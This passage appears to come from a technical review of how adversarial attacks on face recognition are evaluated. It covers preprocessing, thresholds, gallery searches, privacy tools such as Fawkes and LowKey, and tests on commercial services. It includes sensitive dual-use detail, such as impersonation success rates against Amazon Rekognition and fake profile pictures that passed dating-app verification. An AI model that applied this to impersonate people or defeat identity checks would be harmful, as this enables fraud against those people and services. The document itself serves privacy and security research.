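| Budget-allocating | −0.4 | −9.5 | −0.4 | +3.8 | −6.6 |
| Same attack, uniform budget | −3.6 | −17.8 | −0.3 | +4.4 | −17.3 |
| MI-FGSM | −4.7 | −26.6 | −1.5 | +1.8 | −30.9 |

Resampling accounts for most of the loss in every row. Cropping causes much less of it, and almost none for the budget-allocating attack, which already puts 97% of its squared pixel change inside the crop. The landmark shift helps the person hiding, since a badly aligned face is harder to recognise.

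The figures depend on the order of the steps, and each step also includes recalibrating the threshold. In a separate test, MI-FGSM lost between 31.5 and 36.0 points on three of the networks when the sampling grid was rotated by one degree with nothing else changed. In the table, it loses 1.5 points from rotation, presumably because resampling had already weakened the attack.

### The half-pixel test

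Resampling can do great harm to a perturbation that is still in the photograph, because the pixels the network receives depend on how the software resizes the image. Suppose a perturbation adds 16 to every odd column of pixels and subtracts 16 from every even column, and the software halves the width by keeping the odd columns. The network receives a face that is 16 steps brighter everywhere. If the software keeps the even columns instead, which moves the sampling grid by half an output pixel, the face is 16 steps darker. Software that averages neighbouring columns removes the perturbation. A perturbation that brightens a whole cheek survives all three resizing methods.

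Real resizing is less crude, but MI-FGSM calculates each pixel's change through one particular resize and can exploit which pixels that resize reads. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the grid a fraction of an output pixel, with the same scale, crop and content. These are MI-FGSM's dodging rates on 200 whole photographs per network:

| Evaluated network | Original grid | Moved a quarter pixel | Moved half a pixel |
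|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |

A shift of half an output pixel is a little over one pixel of the original photograph. Nobody would notice it, but it removed most of the attack's successes on three networks. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 points on any network.

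FaceNet is the exception because it takes 160-by-160-pixel images, while the surrogates take 112-by-112. The attack never benefited from a shared grid there, so it lost less. When the team made FaceNet use the 112-pixel grid, MI-FGSM's loss between whole photographs and aligned faces grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Part of the apparent transfer between networks therefore comes only from their shrinking photographs in the same way. The same effect may have contributed to FaceNet's poor transfer in RobFR, where each model also resized a 112-pixel crop, though Yang and colleagues did not test for it.

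The budget-allocating attack succeeds less often for another reason, the change in face size. The team rendered aligned crops at several scales. On IR152, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time at the face size it was computed for, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger and 52.3% at 1.47 times. MI-FGSM's success rate had already collapsed at the original size because the aligned crop moved the grid, and changing the scale made little further difference.

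If scale is the cause, the budget-allocating attack should lose less on photographs in which the face already fills the frame. Faces do fill the frame in LADN, the collection of make-up photographs, where the mismatch is only 1.10. On the three newer networks, the attack lost between 0% and 13% of its successes on LADN, compared with 16% to 72% on CelebA-HQ, where the mismatch is 1.31. Some of the LADN success rates were close to 100%, which hides part of any loss. MI-FGSM lost at least 46% of its successes on every network in both collections.

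The two attacks differ in the texture of their perturbations. About 72% of MI-FGSM's squared pixel change is fine detail, while 70% of the other attack's is coarse. When the team made MI-FGSM compute a perturbation on a 64 by 64 grid and then enlarge it, its loss in the half-pixel test shrank from 30.0 points to 1.2. However, its success on whole photographs also fell, from 59.3% to 42.9%.

### An attack that does better on aligned faces

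TIP-IM alters the aligned crop of a face and pastes the result back into the photograph. If a perturbation is tied to the grid on which the attacker computed it, TIP-IM should work less well when an evaluator resizes the whole photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded this prediction before running the test, and it held: TIP-IM's dodging rate was 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned faces. The rate was higher on aligned faces for all four networks, by between 13.6 points (IR152) and 40.6 points (MobileFace).

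Whole-image resizing can change the ranking of attacks as well as their scores. In one comparison of four methods, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points with whole-image resizing but fell within the range of the other three with aligned faces. A larger budget doesn't explain the reversal. With TIP-IM and MI-FGSM both at 16 steps and 50 iterations, the paired cosine shift was still +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM. However, TIP-IM does more computation per iteration. The team's version also differs from the published one in several settings, so its absolute success rates can't be compared with those in the TIP-IM paper.

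Realistic image preparation weakens perturbations that were computed for a different kind of preparation, but it does not make attacks fail in general. When the team computed MI-FGSM partly through the alignment step, its success on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, which is higher than its original score on whole photographs. A low score on aligned faces may mean only that the attacker planned for the wrong image preparation, so a security tester should not take it as proof that the system is safe.

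### Changing only the face detector

Croft, Du and colleagues had already varied the image preparation in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They changed only the detector that cropped the face, and computed and tested every attack on the same ArcFace network, so they did not test transfer between networks. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people from CelebA-HQ and set a threshold for each detector at an FMR of 5%.

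When the attack and the test used the same face detector, nearly every photograph evaded recognition. With different detectors, success fell as low as 22%. That low came from an attack called LowKey, computed on MediaPipe or CenterFace crops and tested on OpenCV crops. Success dropped little between detectors that draw similar boxes, such as YOLOv8 and RetinaFace.

Their figures also show that similarity and success can be only loosely connected. LowKey images computed on MTCNN crops had an average cosine similarity to their clean versions of −0.58 on those crops, 0.39 on OpenCV crops and 0.56 on Dlib crops. Yet 96% dodged recognition with Dlib and 66% with OpenCV. The thresholds for the two detectors must be far apart. Some of the Dlib successes may also be photographs that would have failed to match without an attack, but the results tables give no rate for unaltered photographs.

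Detecting the face again after the photograph is altered can weaken an attack, even with the same detector. In the main tests, the software cropped the altered photograph where it had found the face in the clean one. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered photograph, the face box moved slightly, overlapping the original by about 93%, and LowKey's average cosine similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

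In both studies, a different crop could undo an attack on an unchanged network, but the interpolation method (bilinear, bicubic or area averaging) hardly mattered if the geometry stayed the same. Oddly, in Croft and colleagues' tables, MI-FGSM computed through nearest-neighbour resizing barely altered the embedding, with cosine similarities between 0.87 and 0.99.

The two studies seem to disagree about detectors. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that MI-FGSM dodged recognition 24.4% of the time with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace, although the two detectors' landmarks differed by about 3 pixels. Croft and colleagues found a 78-point drop, but they left out alignment, which removes most of the difference between detectors by mapping any reasonable set of landmarks to the same template. Their result is therefore relevant to systems that use raw detector boxes, and probably overstates the effect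 on systems that align.

When a perturbation moved the detected face, the shift hurt the attack in Croft and colleagues' tests but helped it in the decomposition above. Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute the difference to the image each perturbation was computed for. A perturbation computed for an exact crop becomes less effective when the crop moves, while one computed for the whole photograph doesn't depend on an exact crop and benefits from the bad alignment.

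### How far the result extends

The loss on aligned faces was found for dodging attacks. For impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored their AMT-GAN and DiffAM images with both front ends. At the copied thresholds, success on aligned faces was lower than on whole photographs by 12.8 points for AMT-GAN and 5.7 points for DiffAM. At calibrated thresholds, AMT-GAN lost 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 1.5, and DiffAM gained 8.1 points, almost all of it on MobileFace, so the apparent loss came from the thresholds. Both tools make coarse changes that lost no more than 2.0 points in the half-pixel test. A fine-grained impersonation attack could still lose success on aligned faces, as MI-FGSM did.

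The team also has an interest in the outcome. It designed the budget-allocating attack, which lost the least of the attacks computed on whole photographs, and it proposes computing perturbations through the alignment step as the remedy. But the correction lowers the kind of result the team itself has published, and the remedy helped MI-FGSM, which other researchers designed, far more than it helped the team's attack (50.2 points against 12.2). The best reason to trust the main finding is the InsightFace test, which used none of the team's code in the front end.

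### What to hold fixed and what to publish

To measure the effect of a front end, an evaluator should score the same altered files of the same people against the same references, changing only the front end and recalibrating the threshold each time to keep the FMR the same. The evaluator can then change the network in a separate test. If the front end and the network change together, as when a privacy tool is used against an unfamiliar system, a drop in success could come from either.

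Readers need enough detail to repeat the preparation:

- the surrogate and evaluated networks, with their weights and input sizes
- the detector, landmark template and crop, and whether the landmarks came from the clean or the altered photograph
- the interpolation method and the scaling of pixel values
- the threshold for each front end, its FMR and the photographs used to calibrate it

In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, the scaling of pixel values changed results on individual networks by up to 25 points. Hardware and software versions also affect results. Running the same experiment on two machines changed some success rates by up to 6.3 points, so a difference of that size between two papers may not be meaningful.

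An undocumented interpolation method can sometimes be worked out from the images. The team knew that its altered photographs had a budget of 16 steps, but not how the generating code had shrunk the originals. It shrank the originals with six methods and measured the largest difference between each result and the altered version. Bilinear interpolation gave exactly 16.00 steps, bicubic gave 53 and nearest-neighbour gave 177, so only bilinear matched the budget. The team had first run some measurements with the wrong method, which made the perturbations look three times as large as they were.

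Testing only on aligned faces would be a mistake, just as testing only on whole photographs is. On the newer MobileFaceNet, MI-FGSM computed only for aligned faces had a success rate on whole photographs 28.3 points lower than MI-FGSM computed for whole photographs. Someone who posts a photograph cannot know how a face recognition system will prepare it, so a privacy tool needs a score for each preparation method. The same images can be used for every test.

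## Measuring success when a face is searched against many people

People who alter their photographs to avoid recognition usually worry about searches, in which a company or a police force compares one face with a gallery of thousands or millions. Most of the tests described so far compare an altered photograph with a single reference. A search and a single comparison can give opposite results for the same photograph.

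### How a search decides

Suppose an investigator uses an altered photograph of Clara to search a gallery that contains one photograph of her and one each of 100 other people. The alteration lowered the cosine similarity between her two photographs from 0.60 to 0.24, and the closest photograph of anyone else has a similarity of 0.22 to the altered one. With a match threshold of 0.30, the alteration is a successful dodge in a pairwise test, but the search still ranks Clara first.

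Whether the search identifies Clara depends on what the system does with that entry. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools for avoiding face recognition, describes systems that name a person only if the closest entry is also similar enough. Such a system would return nothing for Clara. But an investigator may also ask for a list of the closest entries, whatever their scores, to check by eye, and Clara would be at the top of that list.

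When a search returns a list of the closest entries, evaluators measure accuracy by rank, and lower accuracy is better for someone trying to hide. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the closest entry shows the right person, and rank-50 accuracy is the share in which the right person appears among the 50 closest entries.

For searches with a threshold, the corresponding error is the false positive rate of a search, which is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return at least one match. If each comparison has a false match rate (FMR) of p and the N entries are independent, this rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An FMR of one in a million sounds very safe, but it gives these results:

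| Entries in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of a false match at 1% when searching a million entries, an operator needs a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 100 million comparisons. Checking that FMR takes about 300 million impostor pairs without a false match.

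Entries in a real gallery are not independent. If a gallery has ten photographs of one stranger, a probe that matches one of them will probably match others, so the true rate is lower than the formula gives. Resemblance within a group raises the rate. At the threshold where the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a gallery of only 100 other women from that group would produce a false match in about 75% of searches.

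### How gallery size changes the meaning of a score

The size of the gallery also affects where a hidden person appears in a list. Suppose that one stranger in a thousand scores higher than Clara's 0.24. The table shows how her position changes as the gallery grows, assuming the strangers' scores are independent and her score stays the same.

| Other people in the gallery | Strangers expected ahead of Clara | Chance she is first | Chance she is in the top 50 |
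|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0% | nearly 0% |

A list of the k closest entries out of N therefore behaves roughly like a match threshold set at an FMR of k/N. The top 50 out of 5,000 people corresponds to the 1% FMR that most privacy papers use, and the top 50 out of a million corresponds to 0.005%. A privacy tool that passes a pairwise test at 1% may fail when someone searches a small gallery, such as the employees of one company, and reads the whole list of results. It may do better than its pairwise score suggests in a very large gallery, where more strangers can rank closer than the right person.

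This applies when the gallery has one photograph per person. If it has several of Clara, one match is enough to identify her. Suppose her altered photograph scores 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.33 against five enrolled ones. The average is 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30, but the score of 0.33 is above it, so the search still identifies her.

### Own photograph or other photographs

Many privacy papers avoid this problem by comparing the altered photograph only with its own unaltered version. Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose tool *Ulixes* adds faint noise to faces, explain that this is enough if the database has one photograph of the person, because a large distance from it prevents a match. If the database has two, a change that moves the face away from one may not move it away from the other, and changes computed for each in turn may cancel out.

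An altered photograph that scores low against its original can still match another photograph of the same person. By the angle bound, if the altered photograph has a cosine of 0.20 with its original, and the original has a cosine of 0.60 with the other photograph, the altered photograph could have a cosine as high as 0.90 with the other one. A score that high is unlikely unless someone deliberately chose the direction in which the embedding moved, but only a test on other photographs can rule out a match.

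In 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated their margin test with one to nine other photographs of each of 142 people from CelebA-HQ, and also counted successes. The table shows how often dodging succeeded at an FMR of 1%, averaged over four networks.

| Reference | MI-FGSM, whole photograph | MI-FGSM, aligned face | Budget-allocating, whole photograph | Budget-allocating, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
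| Own original | 74.7% | 37.2% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of the other photographs | 67.1% | 30.8% | 96.8% | 80.1% |
| Closest of the other photographs | 92.1% | 64.6% | 100% | 96.0% |

Dodging succeeded most often against the closest of the other photographs, even though that comparison gives the searcher several chances to find a match. This is mainly because a stranger also gets several chances to match, so the threshold has to rise with the number of photographs to keep the FMR at 1%. On IR152 with whole photographs, the threshold was 0.228 for one photograph, 0.296 for four and 0.322 for nine. Averaging lowers the threshold because it narrows the spread of strangers' scores. With averaging, the threshold was 0.133 for four photographs and 0.103 for nine. The team calibrated these thresholds on 500 other people, with 20 randomly drawn galleries for each.

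Keeping the single-photograph threshold for a search over nine photographs would make dodging look harder than it is, because a lower threshold is harder to get under. The paper says it would make dodging look easier.

Some of the 92.1% may not be due to the attack, since some unaltered photographs would also fall short of a threshold of 0.322.

The test provides little evidence about large searches because each comparison involved at most nine photographs of one person. The team explicitly leaves retrieval from a gallery of many people as an open question.

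### Fawkes and the altered gallery

So far, the altered photograph has been the probe. The tools that started this line of research were designed for the opposite situation, in which the gallery photographs are altered and the probe is not. A company collects altered photographs that someone has posted online and uses them to build its system. Later, the system is used to identify that person in a new, unaltered picture taken by a security camera or a stalker.

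Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed Fawkes for this situation. It aims to maximize the distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its altered version, within a DSSIM budget of 0.007 (an average SSIM of 0.986, by the usual definition). In practice, Fawkes picks a person whose embeddings lie far from the user's. It then alters each of the user's photographs so that its embedding moves towards that of one of the person's photographs, while the picture stays almost the same. A system built from the altered photographs should then learn to associate the user with the wrong region of embedding space.

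To test Fawkes, the team trained a classifier on photographs of many people, including one user's altered photographs, then gave it clean photographs of that user. The protection success rate was the share of these clean photographs that the classifier assigned to somebody else. The rate was 100% when the classifier used the same underlying network as Fawkes. When the networks differed, it was above 95% if Fawkes computed the changes on a network trained to resist small perturbations.

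Protection also depended on the number of people in the model. It was 68% with only two people and above 99% with more than six. If there are few strangers, there may be nobody closer to the user's real face than the user's own altered photographs.

These are closed-set results, meaning that the system knows everyone it sees. They are also rank-1 results, so they do not measure whether the right name came second. The team tested commercial services on only one person, a co-author. They uploaded 50 altered photographs of that person and tried 32 clean ones. With the stronger version of Fawkes, Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ recognised none of the 32. Even for that one person, 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%.

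### LowKey's search through a million faces

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected to several parts of the Fawkes evaluation. They wrote that large face recognition systems generally use a fixed network and look for the nearest embeddings, rather than training a classifier on each person. Fawkes's commercial tests also used a gallery of only 50 images. Finally, police often compile a list of suspects, so checking only the top result misses much of the risk.

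Their own tool moves a photograph's embedding as far as possible from the original on four networks at once, with and without blurring, while a penalty on LPIPS limits the visible change. They tested it on over 100,000 FaceScrub photographs of 530 known people, with a million photographs of other people as distractors. They set aside a tenth of each known person's photographs as clean probes and put the rest in the gallery. They then altered every gallery photograph of 100 randomly chosen people. A search succeeded at rank k if any of the k closest images showed the right person.

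| Gallery photographs of the person | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, rank 50 | Microsoft, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

At rank 1, Fawkes seems to give a little protection, hiding about 17% of the probes from Amazon after correction for the 6.3% of searches that fail without it. At rank 50, the same correction leaves about 0.5%. In most of the searches that Fawkes disrupted, the right person moved down the list but stayed in the top 50. The Microsoft gallery contained only the 530 known people, because that service updates its model on the photographs it receives.

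The gap between ranks also appears with LowKey when its changes are computed on a single network. In one such test, when a different network ran the searches, the right person came first in 12.4% of them but was in the top 50 in 53.0%. A paper that reported only rank 1 could claim nearly 88% protection, even though the person would still appear on a 50-person police shortlist more than half the time.

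However, rank 50 is not necessarily a severe test. With over a million images in the gallery, it corresponds to an FMR of about one in 20,000. When the team repeated the experiment on UMDFaces, which has about 367,000 images, between 4.5% and 15.1% of rank-50 searches still found the right person despite the full version of LowKey, compared with 0.6% to 5.5% on FaceScrub. They attributed the difference to the smaller gallery, which fits the k/N rule.

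LowKey was less effective on full-size photographs. For ten people with an average of 17 gallery photographs each, Amazon found the right person within the top 50 in 32.5% of searches, even with LowKey at its strongest setting. When the gallery had five photographs of each person, the figure fell to 11%. Each additional photograph gives the searcher another chance, even if all of them are altered, so the team suggests that users change their profile pictures less often.

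### Photographs that can't be changed later

All of these tests use networks that exist when the user alters the photograph. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this is the wrong test. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the user can't change that copy, but the company can keep choosing new networks for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which may be ten years or more. The alteration fails if any one of those networks resists it.

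They tested two ways for a company to exploit this. In one, an adaptive company uses the public privacy tool to alter photographs of other people, then trains its network to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. Before this training, the network failed to identify 55–77% of clean probes of protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, its error rate was no higher for protected users than for anyone else. Another network could tell altered photographs from clean ones with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard the altered photographs or look more closely at the people who posted them.

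A company can wait for a better network that recognizes people despite the changes to their photos. In nearest-neighbour searches over FaceScrub's 530 people, the first version of Fawkes worked only against the network for which it had computed its changes. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked against several standard networks but failed against MagFace and a version of CLIP further trained on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP.

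The dates weaken this as evidence about time. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The first version of Fawkes also failed against networks that were older than it. The tools failed to transfer to networks their makers had not targeted, some of which happened to be new. The team also knew of no actual face recognition system based on CLIP. Their experiment on ordinary object recognition supports the claim about time better. Perturbations computed on leading networks from 2015 worked well on networks of that period but hardly at all on much later ones.

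The argument doesn't depend on those dates, because it requires only one future network that resists the old alteration, and the adaptive experiment shows that a company can make one. Updating the privacy tool does not help with photographs that are already public. When half of a user's photographs had the first version of Fawkes and half had version 1.0, a network's error rate was only 6%, although version 1.0 alone fooled it every time. A single unaltered photograph among the altered ones also greatly reduced protection. Most people already have unaltered photographs online, and a company could choose to collect only photographs from before such tools existed.

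The experiments favour the company in two ways, because the photographs came from curated collections and only one person at a time was hiding. They favour the user in another, because the team counted only the top result, although a list of 50 might be enough for the police. A company can also run two networks and list the best candidate from each. MagFace's top two candidates included the right person 96.8% of the time, against 96.6% for its top candidate alone. Adding a robust network's top candidate instead helped much more, because the two networks make different mistakes.

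### Replies and later evidence

In early 2021, Fawkes's developers reported signs that Microsoft had trained its service against Fawkes, and they released a patch, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). The patch protects only photographs that people alter after installing it. Such training by Microsoft may also explain part of the difference between the developers' perfect score on its service in 2020 and the 74.2% recognition rate that LowKey's makers measured.

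In a survey published at the end of 2021, Wenger and three colleagues, all of whom worked on Fawkes, assume that the recognition system operates at scale and does not single out the user. They concede that current tools would probably fail against a more targeted effort. The assumption is reasonable, but a company can still undo the protection of many people at once, without singling anyone out, by retraining its network on altered photographs or replacing it with a better one.

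*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to get around Fawkes. The searcher takes some clean photographs of the user, makes several altered copies of each, aimed at the different people Fawkes might choose as targets, and trains the system on all of them under the user's name. The searcher also runs Fawkes on each new clean probe, so that its embedding lands near one of those copies. This requires labelled clean photographs of the user, and a searcher who has those may not need such an elaborate method. Cilloni and colleagues report that Fawkes loses almost half its effectiveness when a third of the training photographs are unaltered.

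More recent results suggest that perturbations computed on older networks are less effective against newer ones but can still succeed. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed perturbations through the alignment step on networks from 2016 to 2019 and scored them on aligned faces. Dodging with MI-FGSM succeeded 74.6% of the time on networks of that generation and 47.3% on three newer ones. The budget-allocating attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 83.9%. These scores compare each perturbed face only with the person's own original, so a search against other photographs could give different results. None of the newer networks had been trained against the attacks.

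Fawkes was still available in early 2026, although its last update was in May 2022. BGR suggests that users check whether it still works by giving a chatbot the altered photograph and the original and asking whether they show the same person. This again compares a photograph only with its own original, and on a system that probably isn't the one that would run the search. A chatbot may also answer from the clothes and background. If it answers that the two people are different, that is very weak evidence that a search engine with other photographs of the user would fail to identify them.

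### What today's distance says about a later search

An embedding distance is specific to the network that computed the embeddings. The gallery Wenger and colleagues describe stores the face images as well as their embeddings, so an operator who installs a new network can compute new embeddings from the same images, and distances measured with the old network no longer apply.

The gallery also changes. Adding strangers helps a hidden person by pushing them further down the list, but adding more photographs of that person makes them easier to find. Some operators add the photographs they search with to the gallery. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, keeps pictures of foreign travellers taken at entry points as reference images in a larger government database. A person who has altered every photograph they ever posted can therefore still have an unaltered one in a gallery.

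Measurements made today are therefore more informative when they show that protection fails than when they show that it works. If a clean probe finds the person's altered photographs now, anyone who keeps that network and those files can find them again later, unless the gallery has grown so much that other photographs outrank them. If the probe does not find them, the result holds only for the network, gallery and image preparation tested. For illustration, if each new network had an independent 10% chance of undoing the alteration, the chance that at least one of ten networks did so would be 65%.

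## Judging attacks on commercial services and physical cameras

An evaluator testing a commercial face recognition service cannot see its network, embeddings or front end. The service receives two photographs and returns a confidence score, and the vendor may later replace the network that produces it. Tests with physical cameras are also difficult, because a printed sticker or a pair of glasses produces a slightly different image, and so a different score, every time a camera captures it.

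### What a confidence score means

Amazon's Rekognition gives each pair of faces a score from 0 to 100, but this score is not the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted 300 impostor pairs, whose scores averaged 0.94 and never exceeded 10. On the IR152 network, about 30 of 300 impostor pairs would have a cosine above 0.10, and nearly half would have a negative one. The rescaled form (1 + cos θ)/2 doesn't fit either, since it would put most impostor pairs near 50.

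*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* recovers a cosine from the score by assuming that the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The table uses such a curve with invented constants, score = 100/(1 + e^(−20(cos θ − 0.3))).

| Cosine | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 99.8 |

On this curve, a fall in the score from 99.8 to 98.2 reflects the same 0.1 change in cosine as a fall from 88 to 50, so an average score over many photographs is hard to interpret.

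The score isn't a probability either. The AWS guide *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* says it measures how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, but adds that even a 99% score does not guarantee a match. How often a high-scoring match is correct also depends on the false match rate (FMR) at that score and, in a search, on the size of the gallery.

The interface can also distort a test. According to AWS's developer reference *CompareFaces*, the service by default returns similarity scores only for faces that score at least 80 and lists the others without a score. The average of the returned scores therefore can't fall below 80, however well a dodging attack works, unless the evaluator first sets the threshold parameter to 0. The "confidence" value in the response is the detector's confidence that a region contains a face, not that two faces match.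 If the detector finds no face, the service returns an error instead of a score. A quality filter, off by default, removes blurry or badly posed faces before the comparison, so customers with different filter settings may get different results for the same photograph.

### The threshold behind the headline

AWS recommends a threshold of 99 when accurate matches are important, such as when police narrow a list of candidates for human review. It suggests that 80 may be acceptable for a personal photo collection, where a few wrong matches do little harm. Neither AWS document gives an FMR for either threshold.

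Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii, documents match thresholds for different error rates. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the threshold documented for an FMR of 0.1% on 300 impostor pairs, and five of them (1.7%) matched, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 3.8%. If the true rate were 0.1% and the pairs were independent, the probability of five or more matches would be about 1 in 60,000. The vendor may have measured its rate on quite different photographs, so its figure can't replace calibration on one's own pairs.

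Reported impersonation rates depend heavily on the threshold. The table shows results against Rekognition, in percent. In the first three rows, a generated face counts as a success only if it matches the target person and a classifier also labels it male.

| Attack | Target photographs | At 80 | At 90 | At 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Adaptive*, using the service's scores | FairFace | 93.87 | – | 13.70 |
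| *Non-Adaptive*, using the service's scores | LFW | 91.45 | – | 5.95 |
| *Non-Adaptive*, without the service's scores | LFW | 47.96 | – | 7.06 |
| Earlier attack, as published | LFW | 27.0 | 13.9 | – |
| Earlier attack, rerun by Kim and colleagues | LFW | 21.13 | 9.27 | 0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues | LFW | 99.90 | 99.83 | 92.80 |

An abstract could report both the first and last rows as "93% success against Amazon", but the first is at the default threshold of 80 and the last is at 99, the threshold for high-stakes use. At 99, the first attack's success rate is under 14%. The threshold also changes which of the second and third rows has the higher success rate. Access to the service's scores nearly doubles the rate at 80 but slightly lowers it at 99.

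A loose threshold can also hide improvements. Kim and colleagues tested three successive versions of their attack on LFW. At a threshold of 80, the versions succeeded 99.60%, 99.67% and 99.90% of the time, differences too small to be useful. At a threshold of 99, they succeeded 46.68%, 56.10% and 92.80% of the time.

The two rows for the earlier attack differ although the method is the same. Kim and colleagues suspect that Amazon changed the network between the tests. They used version 7 of the face model, which Amazon announced in December 2023, and the original test probably used version 6. Differences in their reimplementation could also explain the different results. Reports of results on a commercial service therefore need to include the model version and test date, and a result can't be checked once the vendor retires that version.

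A threshold of 99 also rejects some genuine pairs. In Kim and colleagues' examples, some real LFW pairs score below 99, while the corresponding attack images score above it. An evaluator should report the share of genuine pairs that pass at the same threshold, because an operator who finds 99 too strict for honest customers will lower it.

Companies that build on a service choose their own thresholds and may not publish them. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes fake profile pictures that passed live face verification on Bumble and Badoo, two dating apps known to use Rekognition, and to some extent on Tinder. The team used only their own faces and did not report how many attempts they made, so the result shows that such an attack can work on a real product, but not how often.

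### Laboratory predictions and service results

Privacy researchers often test attacks on a laboratory network and use the results to predict success against commercial systems. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked such predictions by submitting the same protected photographs to Face++ (99 photographs) and Rekognition (100). The laboratory columns show dodging success against IR152, which no attack had used as a surrogate.

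| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned face | Face++ | Rekognition at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| MI-FGSM, computed through alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Budget-allocating | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| Budget-allocating, computed through alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

For MI-FGSM, the usual whole-photograph test predicted 72.0% protection, but the measured rate on Face++ was 13.1%. The aligned test predicted 13.0%. This close agreement is partly luck, because the 95% interval for the Face++ figure runs from 7.1% to 20.2% and the aligned test overstated protection by 8 to 10 points in the other three rows. For Face++, the average error was 7.2 points for the aligned test and 31.7 for the whole-photograph test. For Rekognition, the average errors were 23.8 and 48.2 points.

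Image preparation may not be the only cause of the fall from 72.0% to 13.1%, because Face++ also uses a different network. The evaluator cannot switch off the service's alignment to see how much success returns. The Face++ threshold is also uncertain. The team set it at an FMR of 1% on the 300 impostor pairs, so only about three pairs determined it, and the true FMR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

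On Rekognition, the threshold is a bigger problem, because the 300 impostor pairs fit every threshold from 10 to 90 equally well. Over that range, dodging success for the budget-allocating attack computed through alignment rises from 21% to 78%. The usual method, taking the 99th percentile of impostor scores, gives a threshold of 5.40, at which the attack's success rate is only 11%. The team reports the whole range for this reason. The range doesn't include 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for police use, where dodging would be easier still.

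Comparing two attacks on the same photographs and the same service avoids most of these problems, because the network, front end and threshold are identical for both. On Face++, computing the attack through alignment raised success by 43.4 points for MI-FGSM and 27.3 points for the budget-allocating attack. On Rekognition, it raised the success of both attacks at every threshold from 10 to 90, by 8 to 56 points. These results are strong evidence that computing attacks through alignment raises their success, but the size of the gain on Rekognition is uncertain.

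### Stickers, poses and repeated captures

All of these tests sent image files directly to the service. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker in front of a camera would have to print or display the face, which could distort it, and might also have to get past a detector for fake faces.

In a physical test, the number of captures also affects the result. Suppose an impersonation succeeds on 5% of video frames, and the system opens a door if any of 20 frames matches. If the frames were independent, the attacker would get in 64% of the time. Repeated captures make dodging harder, since a person who avoids a match on 90% of frames would avoid one on all 20 only 12% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real rates lie between the single-frame rate and these figures, and measuring them requires testing complete attempts.

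Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *ADVHAT*, tested a printed hat sticker designed to stop an ArcFace network from recognising the wearer. They photographed ten people aged 5 to 36, facing the camera in even light. They compared an ordinary photograph of each person with one in the plain hat, as a baseline, and one in the hat with the sticker.

AdvHat reports how much a sticker on a hat lowers cosine similarity. It deliberately gives no dodging rate, because the threshold for success varies with the purpose of the system. In a search test on the IJB-B collection, the threshold for ArcFace ranged from 0.328 at a false accept rate of 10% to 0.823 at 0.1%. The sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten people. The exceptions were the two children under 10, whose similarity was already lower in the plain hat.

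Their results do support a rough success rate. With the sticker, nine of the ten people scored below 0.2, so they would fail to match at every threshold in the range. That is a 90% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%. At the strict end of the range, however, the sticker may contribute little, since someone who scores 0.75 in a plain hat already fails a threshold of 0.823.

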